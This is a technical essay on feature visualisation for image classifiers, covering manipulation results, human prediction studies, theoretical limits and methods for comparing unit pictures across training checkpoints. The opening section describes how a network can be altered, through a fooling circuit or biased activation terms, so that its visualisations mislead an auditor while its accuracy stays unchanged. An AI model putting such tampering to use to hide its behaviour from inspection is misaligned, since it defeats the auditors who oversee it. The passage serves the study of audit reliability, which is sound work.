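The classifier has to recognise synthetic images at every stage of the optimisation. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on about 1.28 million photographs and 472,500 images from different stages, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. They could then make a painting such as the Mona Lisa appear as A's picture by writing it into the weights of D. They also fitted the circuit to the whole output layer of Inception-V1, an older photograph classifier also known as GoogLeNet, so that each class displayed the picture of a class 100 places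 away in the list. Accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Unusual photographs wouldn't readily expose the tampering either, since the altered network gave the same answer as the original 98.6% of the time on NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes.

Another of their methods needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually drive a unit far above anything that photographs produce, so they added a term with a large negative bias to each unit's activation. The term stays at zero for photographs and switches on only at extreme activations, where it steers the optimisation. In one layer of a ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly the same picture, although they still responded differently to photographs and the network's accuracy didn't change. On a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, the same method lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

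This kind of tampering takes deliberate effort, so researchers who trained the network themselves have little reason to worry about it. The danger is to an auditor who receives a network from a company with something to hide, such as a model that uses gender to make decisions. Later researchers altered pictures by fine-tuning a network, and also changed which dataset images activate a unit most without changing its synthetic pictures.

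A milder version of the problem occurs in ordinary networks. In three ResNets, between 2.3% and 4.4% of units, counting each position in a channel separately, stayed at zero for every image in ImageNet's training set. Inception-V1 had almost none. Fewer than 1% of whole channels in the ResNets were silent, but when Geirhos and colleagues made pictures of some of them, the pictures looked just like those of working channels. A digit reader could also have hidden units that produce attractive pictures but play no part in reading digits. Even an active unit's contribution depends on where its output goes, which activation maximisation doesn't examine.

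### Comparing the routes of pictures and photographs

Output units are a good test case because we know what they should respond to. If the picture for "crocodile" explains how the network recognises crocodiles, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of crocodiles do. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in an unaltered Inception-V1, using ten randomly chosen classes, ten pictures per class, and only photographs that the network classified correctly.

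Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. For two images, the computer ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest and correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Since even unrelated photographs have something in common, they rescaled the result:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{picture}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

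Here $\rho_{\text{picture}}$ compares the synthetic pictures with photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class, and $\rho_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs across classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, for instance, $s$ would be 0.1. (Comparing every pair of photographs at every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample.)

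Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, $s$ was close to 0. In many of these layers, crocodile photographs produced activations no more similar to those for crocodile pictures than to those for pizza photographs. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that early layers respond differently to synthetic images because of their odd colours and textures. Their concern is the lack of similarity in the later layers that *Feature Visualization* describes as responding to parts of objects. To check whether any unfamiliar image would produce such different responses, they took new baselines from NINCO and from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs with the same classes as ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in those sets still produced more similar responses than synthetic images and ImageNet photographs did. Synthetic images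 may still be much stranger than the photographs in either set.

The result covers one network, its output units, and the method from *Feature Visualization*. It may not hold for a small digit classifier, which has only a few layers between the pixels and the output, though the comparison would be quick to run there. A good score also wouldn't prove that a picture is faithful to the unit. If every cow in the data stands on grass and the unit responds only to grass, a realistic picture of a cow on grass would still score well.

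### What the highest and lowest points can guarantee

The theoretical part of the paper treats understanding a unit as being able to predict its response. Let $f(x)$ be the unit's response to an image $x$, with the response and every pixel between 0 and 1. A viewer is given the images with the highest and lowest responses, along with those responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer must then predict $f(x)$ for new images.

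Always guessing the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ gives an error of at most $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. The theorem is that no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error if the viewer knows only that $f$ is a neural network. For every unit and every way of reading, some network has the same two images and the same two responses, but the prediction is off by at least half the range on some image. This holds even if the viewer also knows that the network has the lowest possible average loss on some distribution of data.

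The images that most and least activate a unit don't show how it responds to images in between. Suppose a unit sees a single pixel and its response is 0 for black and 1 for white. The response might stay at 0 until mid-grey and then rise steadily to 1, or it might rise steadily to 1 by mid-grey and stay there. The minimum and maximum are the same in both cases, so a viewer who sees only those can't tell which is true, and any prediction for mid-grey will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. A small neural network can compute either function.

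A companion theorem shows that the viewer can't always tell even whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum. This problem also affects linear units with several inputs. The four-pixel unit in the previous section had weights $(4, -2, 2, -1)$, so its best image is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$, with an activation of 6, and its worst is $(0, 1, 0, 1)$, with an activation of −3. A unit with weights $(1, -2, 5, -1)$ has the same best and worst images and the same two activations. But an image with ink only in the first pixel gives 4 for the first unit and 1 for the second. Since the midpoint is 1.5, that response is nearer the maximum for the first unit and nearer the minimum for the second.

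Fixing the image's norm instead of limiting each pixel would remove the ambiguity, because the picture of a linear unit would then show the relative sizes of all its weights. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about regularisation. Without such help, they find a full guarantee only for constant functions and linear functions of a single input. Knowing that the response can change only slowly as the image changes can also be enough to tell high responses from low ones.

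This worst-case result proves that a misleading rival exists, but not how often training produces one. It also counts errors on every possible image, including pure noise, while someone studying a digit reader cares mostly about digits. So the theorem rules out trusting a picture of an unknown network on principle, but a viewer might still predict quite well in practice.

### Can people predict a unit's response?

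Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether synthetic images help people predict what activates a channel of Inception-V1. Ten participants looked at nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. Without reference images, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With synthetic images, they scored 82%. With real photographs, which were meant only as a baseline, they scored 92%, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

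In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs, a wider gap than in the first. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they scored 64% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants scored only slightly higher on channels that researchers had picked for their clear pictures than on random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

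Photographs had an advantage in this task because participants had to judge other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people want to know how units behave on natural images. But the task doesn't test whether synthetic images help people tell causes from correlations, since a participant who mistakes a bird channel for a branch channel can still get the right answer.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph affects a channel's activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates the channel. In one copy, a square hid the region that mattered most for the channel's activation, and in the other, a square hid the region that mattered least. Participants chose the copy they thought would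 activate the channel more. The experiment had five conditions, with 50 online participants in each.

Participants scored 67% with synthetic references and 60% with none. They scored 66% to 67% with real photographs, with a mixture of real and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the key patch. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points. Because the squares were all the same size, they couldn't isolate the relevant part very precisely, but that doesn't explain why synthetic images had no advantage over photographs.

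*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, has a useful measure for such results:

$$\text{explanation utility} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

By this measure, the synthetic images added about 7 percentage points in the task with covered squares and roughly 30 in the original experiment with ten people. The size of the gain clearly depends a great deal on which questions people are asked.

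*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the easier task, without the squares, on 767 units from nine networks, collecting over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. People scored around 80% with real photographs, and they did better with photographs than with synthetic images in every network tested with both. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were more helpful than those from the standard version, but still far less helpful than photographs. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than Inception-V1.

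Scores also fell sharply when the two photographs in a question had less extreme activations. This is probably the most worrying result for studying generalisation, because a sloppy 4 that could pass for a 9 will tend to produce a middling activation. All of these studies used photograph classifiers, so the exact percentages may not hold for digit classifiers.

Geirhos and colleagues took 84 Inception-V1 units from the 2023 study, started activation maximisation from photographs that already activated them strongly, and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. People made better predictions about units whose gradient changed direction less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36). This would fit with nearly linear units being easier to understand, but the evidence is thin, because a different measure, based on how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed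 no relationship.

### Pictures as hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can accept most of these results. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges that the method will never give a complete understanding on its own and presents it as one tool among several. On this view, researchers use a picture to form a hypothesis, such as "this unit responds to the gap at the top of a 4", and then test it with other experiments. Geirhos and colleagues don't regard the method as a dead end. They similarly recommend using pictures to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside dataset examples.

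The human studies are weaker evidence against using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses. They measured how well people predict from images alone, but a hypothesis that is wrong a third of the time can still be useful if someone tests it. A synthetic image may also suggest an idea that real examples would not, such as the edge network's reliance on the margins.

Other researchers have responded by keeping the picture closer to real images. VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, matches the activations of real images in several layers, so its pictures should do better in the comparison of routes. But a good score would be weaker evidence, because the method already optimises for part of what the comparison measures. An image natural enough to fool the classifier in the fooling circuit would also reach the real unit F instead of the decoy, although whoever built the circuit could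 retrain the classifier.

Even a method designed to stay close to natural images has to move a long way from them to show a very strong response. Zhou and colleagues show this in a small simulation where they know the "natural" distribution exactly. They measure the distance from it by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Their method gave a distance of 0.15 when they asked for an average activation of 5, and 0.51 when they asked for 7. Keeping only examples above a cut-off gave larger distances at the same two levels, 0.20 and 0.62.

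### Four checks on a single picture

**Repeating from several starting images.** A researcher can remake the picture from, say, ten random starts with the same settings and record the final activations. Shifts in position usually matter little. Different strokes are more worrying, as is one run reaching a much higher activation than the others, which means the others stopped at lower peaks. Different pictures with similar activations could be facets of the unit, and dataset examples can help confirm that. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence that the picture is right, because the tampered ResNet-50 layer gave the same misleading pictures whether the optimisation started from noise or a photograph.

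**Compare with top, middle and low dataset examples.** For a digit reader, this means running all 10,000 test digits through the network and sorting them by the unit's activation. The middle of the list is important because a feature that produces, in Borowski and colleagues' example, only 70% of the maximum activation may not appear in the synthetic picture. The picture may be misleading if its main shape is missing from the top digits or is just as common among the lowest. Another warning sign is if the picture activates the unit many times more strongly than any real digit does, since it then shows the unit in a range it never enters in use. If the unit is zero for every digit, its picture is irrelevant to how the network reads them. For an output unit, the researcher can also compute $s$ for each hidden layer, and values near 0 are a bad sign.

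**Predicting responses to new images.** If the picture for the digit 4 has an open top, the researcher might predict that closing the gap in real 4s will lower the logit for 4, and that lengthening the tail will barely change it. They should write the predictions down before running the network. Someone who hasn't seen the picture should make predictions for the same images, because people can guess the effects of many changes to a digit without it. If seeing the picture doesn't make predictions more accurate, that counts against the picture, but a small test can't establish this. In the experiment with covered squares, the gap was 67% against 60%, and each condition would need about 380 independent predictions for a gap that size to be twice its standard error.

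One check is to repeat the visualisation with the same settings on an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. Any structure in these pictures comes from the architecture, the regulariser, the chance values of the weights or the viewer's imagination. A colleague can then try to sort shuffled pictures from the trained and untrained networks. The researcher should worry if the colleague can't tell them apart, or sees pen strokes in the untrained network's pictures. If the prior is a generator trained on digits, even the untrained network will probably yield neat digits, so neat digits from the trained network are poor evidence of what it has learned.

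## Making pictures comparable across training

A unit's picture at epoch 10 may differ from its picture at epoch 3 because the network changed or because the researcher made the two pictures differently. A series of pictures is only useful if the researcher can tell these causes apart. This requires holding everything except the weights constant and, where that isn't possible, measuring how much the pictures vary for other reasons.

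### Choosing the checkpoints

Networks usually change fastest at the start of training, so early checkpoints should be close together. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) took a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on celebrity faces. They made pictures of the same channels after 0, 10, 20, 30, 60, 150, 1,000 and 3,000 updates, using batches of only ten images to see the first few updates in detail. Facial features appeared in the pictures after training on 100 to 600 faces. The whole run covered less than a sixth of an epoch, so a first checkpoint at the end of the epoch would have come after all of these changes.

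Later checkpoints can be spaced further apart, but they have to continue far enough into training. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* shows features at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. The lower layers settle within a few epochs, while the upper layers take 40 to 50. In a 400-epoch run described in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), the units' interpretability scores changed mostly in the first 100 epochs.

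Wide gaps between checkpoints also hide how a change happened. *LatentLens* (2026) measures how much of the image information passed into a language model is interpretable, at steps 100, 1,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of training. In the deeper layers the share was 17% at step 1,000 and close to its final level at step 6,000, with no measurements in between to show whether the rise was sudden or gradual.

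For the small digit reader from the first section, an epoch is 600 updates if each batch has 100 images. A reasonable schedule would be updates 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 600, then epochs 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. Ten evenly spaced checkpoints over the same 300 epochs would put the first one at update 18,000. Each checkpoint's 59,000 weights take up only about a quarter of a megabyte, so a researcher can save many more checkpoints than they plan to visualise and go back to the extra ones if the pictures change abruptly.

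### Keeping the settings fixed

Each checkpoint should get the same starting noise, regulariser and number of steps. Different starting noise can produce different pictures even when the weights are identical. The random shifts and rotations during optimisation need a fixed seed for the same reason.

The regulariser and the image size must stay the same across checkpoints because both affect the picture. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) enlarged the image by a factor of 3.5 for some output units of a photograph classifier and ran five times as many optimisation steps. The new pictures combined patterns at several angles and scales, which the thesis attributes to the larger size. Making this change halfway through a series would make the unit seem to have acquired new facets.

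The same number of optimisation steps can change the image by different amounts at different checkpoints. At an early checkpoint, a unit with small weights has small gradients, so a fixed step size moves the image less, and the picture may be grey only because the optimiser barely changed the starting image. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) avoids this by giving every step the same length, whatever the size of the gradient. Running the optimiser for, say, four times as long on a few checkpoints is still a useful way to check whether the pictures change.

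A learned prior can favour some checkpoints over others. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a generator trained to reconstruct photographs from the activations of one fully trained network. Its pictures were best for networks with the same architecture as that one and got worse as the architectures became less similar. Early checkpoints also differ from the fully trained network, so the pictures may have become clearer during training partly because the network became more like the one the generator was trained on.

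The effect may be small, since the generator could also produce blurry and cut-up images and still gave sensible pictures for under-trained networks. Making a second series with a simple penalty would test this more directly.

### Fresh starts and false continuity

Optimising from several starts at each checkpoint shows how much the picture depends on the starting noise. Erhan and colleagues used nine starts per unit and kept the image with the highest activation. They also suggested averaging the images or showing all of them. Showing all of them is safest for a series of checkpoints, because an average of two different pictures may resemble neither, and the picture with the highest activation can change from one checkpoint to the next even if the set as a whole stays the same.

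Starting each optimisation from the previous checkpoint's image takes fewer steps and makes a smooth film, but the smoothness may be false. Take the linear unit with weights $(4, -2, 2, -1)$ and pixels limited to between 0 and 1, whose picture is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. Suppose further training changes the third weight to 0, so that the unit no longer responds to that pixel. Starting from uniform grey gives $(1, 0, 0.5, 0)$, with the third pixel left at its starting value. Starting from the old picture gives $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ again, because the third pixel keeps its value from the earlier checkpoint.

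In a deep network, the old image may also keep the optimiser on an old peak after a higher one has formed elsewhere. So the main series should use fresh starts. A continued series can still test whether an old peak has survived. Running it backwards as well, from the last checkpoint to the first, shows how much the starting image matters. If the two directions give different pictures at the same checkpoint, the starting image determined at least part of them.

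### Faults that look like learning

Weights often keep growing after a network has learned to classify most of its training images, because larger logits make correct answers more confident and so lower the loss. Larger weights increase the activation relative to the penalty when a picture is optimised. With the penalty $\lambda\|x\|^2$, a linear unit's picture is $w/(2\lambda)$, so its contrast grows in proportion to the weights.

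For $w = (4, -2, 2, -1)$ and $\lambda = 10$, the picture is $(0.2, -0.1, 0.1, -0.05)$. If training doubles every weight, the picture becomes $(0.4, -0.2, 0.2, -0.1)$. The contrast between the brightest and darkest pixels doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and the activation rises from 1.25 to 5, but the pattern is the same. In a series of pictures from across training, this would look like a faint feature becoming strong.

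Other penalties can even make new parts appear. In the previous example, a penalty of 3 times the sum of the absolute pixel values gave the picture $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ because the third weight, 2, was less than 3. When the weights double, the third weight becomes 4 and the picture becomes $(1, 0, 1, 0)$. The picture looks as if it has gained a stroke, although the unit still weighs the pixels in the same proportions.

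Fixing the image's norm at $r$ solves this, because the picture of a linear unit is then $r\,w/\|w\|$ however large the weights are. Erhan and colleagues did this by rescaling the image after every step to the average norm of the training images. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) penalises the norm instead, but its reason, that the image's direction in input space is what matters, applies here too. Someone who needs to keep a penalty can divide the activation by its standard deviation over a fixed set of real images, recalculated at each checkpoint. For a linear unit, doubling the weights doubles both the activation and its standard deviation, so the ratio stays the same.

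The way the pictures are displayed can bring the problem back or hide it. Stretching every picture to the full range from black to white removes differences in contrast, but makes an untrained network's faint noise look as bold as a pen stroke. Zeiler and Fergus enhanced the colour contrast in their series. The display rule should be the same for every checkpoint.

The series by Zeiler and Fergus shows, for each feature, a reconstruction from the training image that activates it most. They note that sudden jumps in appearance result from a change in which image activates the feature most. Such a jump may take very little learning. If one image of a 4 activates a unit at 5.1 and another at 5.0, and the second rises to 5.2 at the next checkpoint, the picture changes completely after a 4% change in one activation. Showing the top nine images makes these jumps less likely to mislead. It also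 helps to record the unit's activations on the same 10,000 test digits at every checkpoint and compute the rank correlation between checkpoints, which would barely change in this case.

A small change in the weights can send the optimiser to a different local maximum, for instance from a 7 with a crossbar to a 7 without one, even though both maxima may have existed all along. Running the optimiser from several starting points at each checkpoint helps to show this, as does continuing from the old picture in the new network to see whether it is still near a maximum. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) points out that the top dataset examples may reflect noise, while optimisation can get stuck in local optima. If the top examples and the optimised picture change at the same checkpoint, it is more likely that the unit itself has changed.

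If hidden unit 12 detects closed loops at epoch 3 but unit 40 does so instead by epoch 10, the series of pictures for unit 12 would make it look as though the network had lost the feature. *Network Dissection* (2017) suggests that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations within each batch, lets a network easily rotate a layer's axes during training. A feature that one unit detected could then spread over a combination of units.

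A role can also move between layers. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) reports that the layer in which a feature is easiest to detect can change, mostly early in training. So before concluding that a feature has disappeared, a researcher should search the old unit's whole layer and the neighbouring layers for a unit or direction whose activations on a fixed set of images correlate with the old unit's. Output units don't have this problem, because the labels tie each one to its digit throughout training.

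### Measuring change

Szabó and colleagues see the human tendency to make up stories about ambiguous images as the main risk of their approach, and say that claims about networks need quantitative follow-up. Measurement is also needed when there are too many images to judge by eye. *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale*, for example, compares more than a million synthesised images from training with and without random colour changes.

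The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between two pictures $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

It ignores contrast, so the two pictures from the doubled weights have a similarity of exactly 1. But it is very sensitive to position. Two black images with the same vertical stroke, one pixel wide and one column apart, have no stroke pixels in common, so their similarity is 0. Taking the highest similarity over shifts of a few pixels reduces this sensitivity. One can also compare the activations that the two pictures produce in a reference network, which has to stay the same for the whole series so that the measure doesn't change along with the network being trained.

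Similarity scores between pictures from different checkpoints are hard to interpret without a baseline, which can be measured by comparing pictures generated from different starting points at the same checkpoint. If pictures from different starting points at epoch 5 have an average similarity of 0.8, and comparing epoch 5 pictures with epoch 6 pictures from different starting points also gives an average of 0.8, the comparison gives no evidence of change between the two epochs.

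Cross-activation measures change through the unit's own response. Erhan and colleagues fed the picture for each unit to every other unit and found that most pictures were fairly specific to their own unit. The same idea works across time: feed the picture from checkpoint $s$, called $x_s$, to the unit at checkpoint $t$, whose activation is $a_t$. The cross-activation ratio is

$$R_{s,t} = \frac{a_t(x_s) - a_t(0)}{a_t(x_t) - a_t(0)}$$

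where $a_t(0)$ is the activation for a blank image. Subtracting it is necessary because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a logit of zero has no special meaning. The denominator shows how strongly the unit responds to its current picture, which removes the effect of growing weights. All pictures should have the same norm.

The numbers below are invented. They are for the output unit for the digit 4 at four epochs. Each entry gives the unit's activation minus its activation on a blank image, followed by $R_{s,t}$ in brackets.

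| Picture from | Unit at epoch 1 | Unit at epoch 3 | Unit at epoch 10 | Unit at epoch 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 2.0 (1.00) | 3.2 (0.80) | 2.4 (0.30) | 3.0 (0.30) |
| Epoch 3 | 1.5 (0.75) | 4.0 (1.00) | 5.6 (0.70) | 7.0 (0.70) |
| Epoch 10 | 0.6 (0.30) | 2.0 (0.50) | 8.0 (1.00) | 10.5 (1.05) |
| Epoch 50 | 0.5 (0.25) | 1.8 (0.45) | 7.6 (0.95) | 10.0 (1.00) |

The ratios for the epoch 3 picture fell from 1.00 to 0.70, so the unit became less specialised in it during training. The picture's activations still rose, from 4.0 at epoch 3 to 5.6 at epoch 10 and 7.0 at epoch 50, because activations rose overall. The unit's response to other patterns rose faster.

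Most of the change happens between epochs 3 and 10. The epoch 10 unit responds 0.70 times as strongly to the epoch 3 picture as to its own, but the epoch 3 unit responds only 0.50 times as strongly to the epoch 10 picture as to its own. This would fit a unit that kept an old pattern and added another, perhaps the tail of the 4. A researcher could test this by erasing the tail from the epoch 10 picture and checking whether the activation falls at epoch 10 but not at epoch 3. For a linear unit, $R_{s,t}$ is the cosine of the angle between its weights at the two epochs, so swapping the epochs would not change it. The difference between 0.70 and 0.50 therefore means that the unit is nonlinear or that the optimiser missed a peak.

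The unit hardly changed between epochs 10 and 50, however different the two pictures look. The ratio of 1.05 means that the epoch 10 picture activates the epoch 50 unit more strongly than the picture optimised for it. The search at epoch 50 therefore did not find the highest activation, and it needs more starts or more steps.

Low ratios need a baseline too. If the picture of a 0 also gets 0.30 from the epoch 50 unit, the 0.30 for the epoch 1 picture is not evidence that anything specific to a 4 survived. Speckle can also lower a ratio, because it depends on fine details of the weights that may change while the main strokes stay the same. Repeating the calculation with slightly blurred pictures would help show whether speckle is responsible.

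Another option is to plot an interpretability score over training. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced one that needs no human judges and correlates well with human measurements. But changes in such a score are hard to interpret. In the 400-epoch run in *SemanticLens*, a measure of the units' clarity fell with training, although better-trained models elsewhere in the paper had higher clarity. *SemanticLens* gives overfitting to the small training set as a possible explanation for the fall.

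### Control runs

The series needs at least three control runs, with the same visualisation settings throughout.

**An untrained network** serves as a control by showing what is there before learning. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) compared single neurons with clusters of activity and found that the gap in interpretability between them already existed at initialisation. Training changed which kind of property best predicted the responses, from simple ones such as colour to the image's label. Without this control, one could easily have attributed the gap to training. Similarly, in language models, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that its new method gave higher interpretability scores even to random matrices, so comparing only the trained ones would have exaggerated the improvement.

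**A second random seed** changes the initial weights and the order of the training images. If the open top of the 4 appears before the tail in one run and after it in another, the order in which these features appear isn't a stable property of the task. Five seeds would be better than two. Hidden unit 12 in one run has no particular relation to hidden unit 12 in another, so only output units can be compared directly. For hidden layers, summaries of the whole layer may be more stable. *Network Dissection* found similar numbers of interpretable detectors in networks with different random initialisations. A researcher can separate the seed's two effects by keeping the initial weights and changing only the order of the images.

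**Training on shuffled labels** removes the connection between a digit's shape and its label. The researcher shuffles the training labels once and then keeps them fixed. The images, the number of examples per label and the architecture stay the same, but the network can fit the labels only by memorising. If contrast grows or noise fades in this run too, then neither is evidence of generalisation in the main run. (A later section covers the results of such training.)

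Shuffled labels take longer to learn, so it helps to compare the runs both after equal numbers of updates and at equal training accuracy. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* gave its overfit and well-trained networks the same number of updates. The small digit reader might have too few weights to memorise 60,000 random labels, in which case both runs should use fewer images.

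### What a report should state

- **Training:** the architecture, data, batch size, learning-rate schedule and seeds, with training and test accuracy at every checkpoint shown.
- **Checkpoints:** their positions in updates as well as epochs, and whether the researcher chose them before seeing the pictures.
- **Units:** which ones, and how the researcher chose them. Szabó and colleagues acknowledge how close highlighting is to cherry-picking. They published their full collection and showed the first four channels of every seventh layer as an unbiased sample.
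- **Optimisation:** the objective (for example logit or probability), image size, regulariser and its strength, step rule, number of steps and random transformations. *Feature Visualization* is a good model, since it lists its settings down to the learning rate of 0.05.
- **Starts:** how many per checkpoint, whether they were fresh, and which of the resulting images appear in the series.
- **Display:** any change to contrast or colour, and whether it was the same at every checkpoint.
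- **Activations:** the final value for each picture, beside the highest value for any real image at that checkpoint. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) uses a relative activation of this kind, where a value above 1 means that the synthetic image beat the natural ones.
- **Change:** picture similarities with their baseline from repeated starts, and the full cross-activation table.
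- **Controls:** pictures and measurements from the untrained, second-seed and shuffled-label networks, including any that show the same trend as the main run.

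## How the pictures of output units change

Each output unit has the same role throughout training, so pictures of output units are the easiest to compare across checkpoints. For the simplest digit classifier, we can work out on paper what the first picture looks like and why the later ones differ from it.

### The first step draws an average digit

Softmax regression is a classifier with no hidden layers. Each output unit $k$ has one weight per pixel, and its logit is $a_k = w_k \cdot x$. (A bias wouldn't affect the picture.) Training lowers the loss, which is $-\log P$ for the correct digit, averaged over the $N$ training images. Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if image $n$ shows digit $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $P_{nk}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to digit $k$. One step of gradient descent on the whole training set is then

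$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_n (y_{nk} - P_{nk})\, x_n$$

If the weights start at zero, every logit is 0 and every probability is 1/10. Each 4 adds 0.9 times its own pixels to the weights for 4, and every other digit subtracts 0.1 times its own. When each digit makes up a tenth of the training set, which is nearly true of MNIST, the sum comes to

$$w_k = \frac{\eta}{10}\,(\mu_k - \mu)$$

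where $\mu_k$ is the average image of digit $k$ and $\mu$ is the average of all the images. With a fixed norm, the picture of a linear unit is its weights, rescaled. So the first picture for the digit 4 is a blurred 4 with a blurred average digit subtracted from it. Suppose a pixel in the gap at the top of the 4 has an average grey level of 0.1 among 4s and 0.4 among all digits. Its weight is negative, and the gap shows up as a dark patch after a single step.

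Every later step also adds and subtracts training images, but no longer in equal amounts. The factor $y_{nk} - P_{nk}$ is the remaining error on image $n$. Once the classifier gives a typical 4 a probability of 0.99, that image adds only 0.01 times its pixels, while an unusual 4 with a probability of 0.40 adds 0.60 times its pixels. A 9 given a 0.30 probability of being a 4 subtracts 0.30 times its pixels. Unusual 4s, and 9s that look like 4s, therefore have more and more influence on how the picture changes.

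### When a rare style becomes visible

A toy example with two pixels, A and B, shows how long this can take. A single logistic unit without a bias computes the probability $1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of the pixels. Of the 20 training images, nine have ink only in pixel A (the common style) and one has ink only in pixel B (the rare style). These ten have a target of 1. The other ten are blank and have a target of 0. They never change the weights because a blank pixel contributes nothing to the gradient.

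Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If $v$ is the weight of either pixel, it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{c}{1 + e^{v}}$$

where $c$ is the share of training images with ink in that pixel: 9/20 = 0.45 for A and 1/20 = 0.05 for B. Multiplying both sides by $1 + e^v$ and integrating from $v = 0$ gives

$$v + e^{v} = ct + 1$$

Solving this numerically for each pixel gives the following values.

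| Time | Weight of A | Weight of B | Ratio A:B | Probability for a common image | Probability for the rare image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | near 0 | near 0 | 9.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 6.0 | 80% | 56% |
| 100 | 3.74 | 1.50 | 2.5 | 98% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 6.10 | 3.85 | 1.6 | 99.8% | 98% |

At first, A's weight grows nine times as fast as B's. As the unit's errors on the common images shrink, A's weight grows more slowly, while B's keeps growing. The difference between the weights eventually settles near $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Because both weights continue to grow, their ratio approaches 1.

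In a picture with norm 1, the brightness of pixel B rises from 0.11 at the start to 0.16 at $t = 10$, 0.37 at $t = 100$ and 0.53 at $t = 1{,}000$. A viewer might not notice the rare style until $t = 100$. But the unit gives the rare image a probability above 50% from the first instant, so a style can appear in the pictures long after the unit starts to classify it correctly. The delay depends on how the researcher makes the picture. If each pixel can take any value from 0 to 1, the best image is $(1, 1)$ at every moment after the start, and both styles appear immediately.

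The same equations would hold if pixel B were a speck of dirt on one training image instead of a rare way of writing. A detail that appears late could therefore be a real style or a memorised accident, and telling which requires images outside the training set. Real digits also overlap, unlike the images in the toy example. A 7 with a crossbar shares most of its ink with a 7 without one, so the weights for the common style already help with the rare one, and the crossbar may gain weight more slowly.

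### Simple statistics before complex ones

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found a similar start to training in a slightly richer case. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches.) They trained a single neuron to separate two classes of points, and its weights first aligned with the difference between the class averages, which I'll write as $m$. They then moved towards

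$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} m$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, which records how pairs of inputs vary together among members of the same class. Only later did the weights reflect higher-order statistics, which describe relations among more than two inputs. The boundary between the classes was a straight line throughout, so the neuron didn't learn a more complex kind of function. It used more of the information in the data.

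The second stage can make a picture harder to read while the classifier improves. Take two neighbouring pixels that both tend to have more ink in 4s than in other digits, by 1.0 and 0.8 in some unit. Within each class, both pixels have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, since a stroke that covers one usually covers the other. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} m = \begin{pmatrix} 1.47 \\ -0.53 \end{pmatrix}$$

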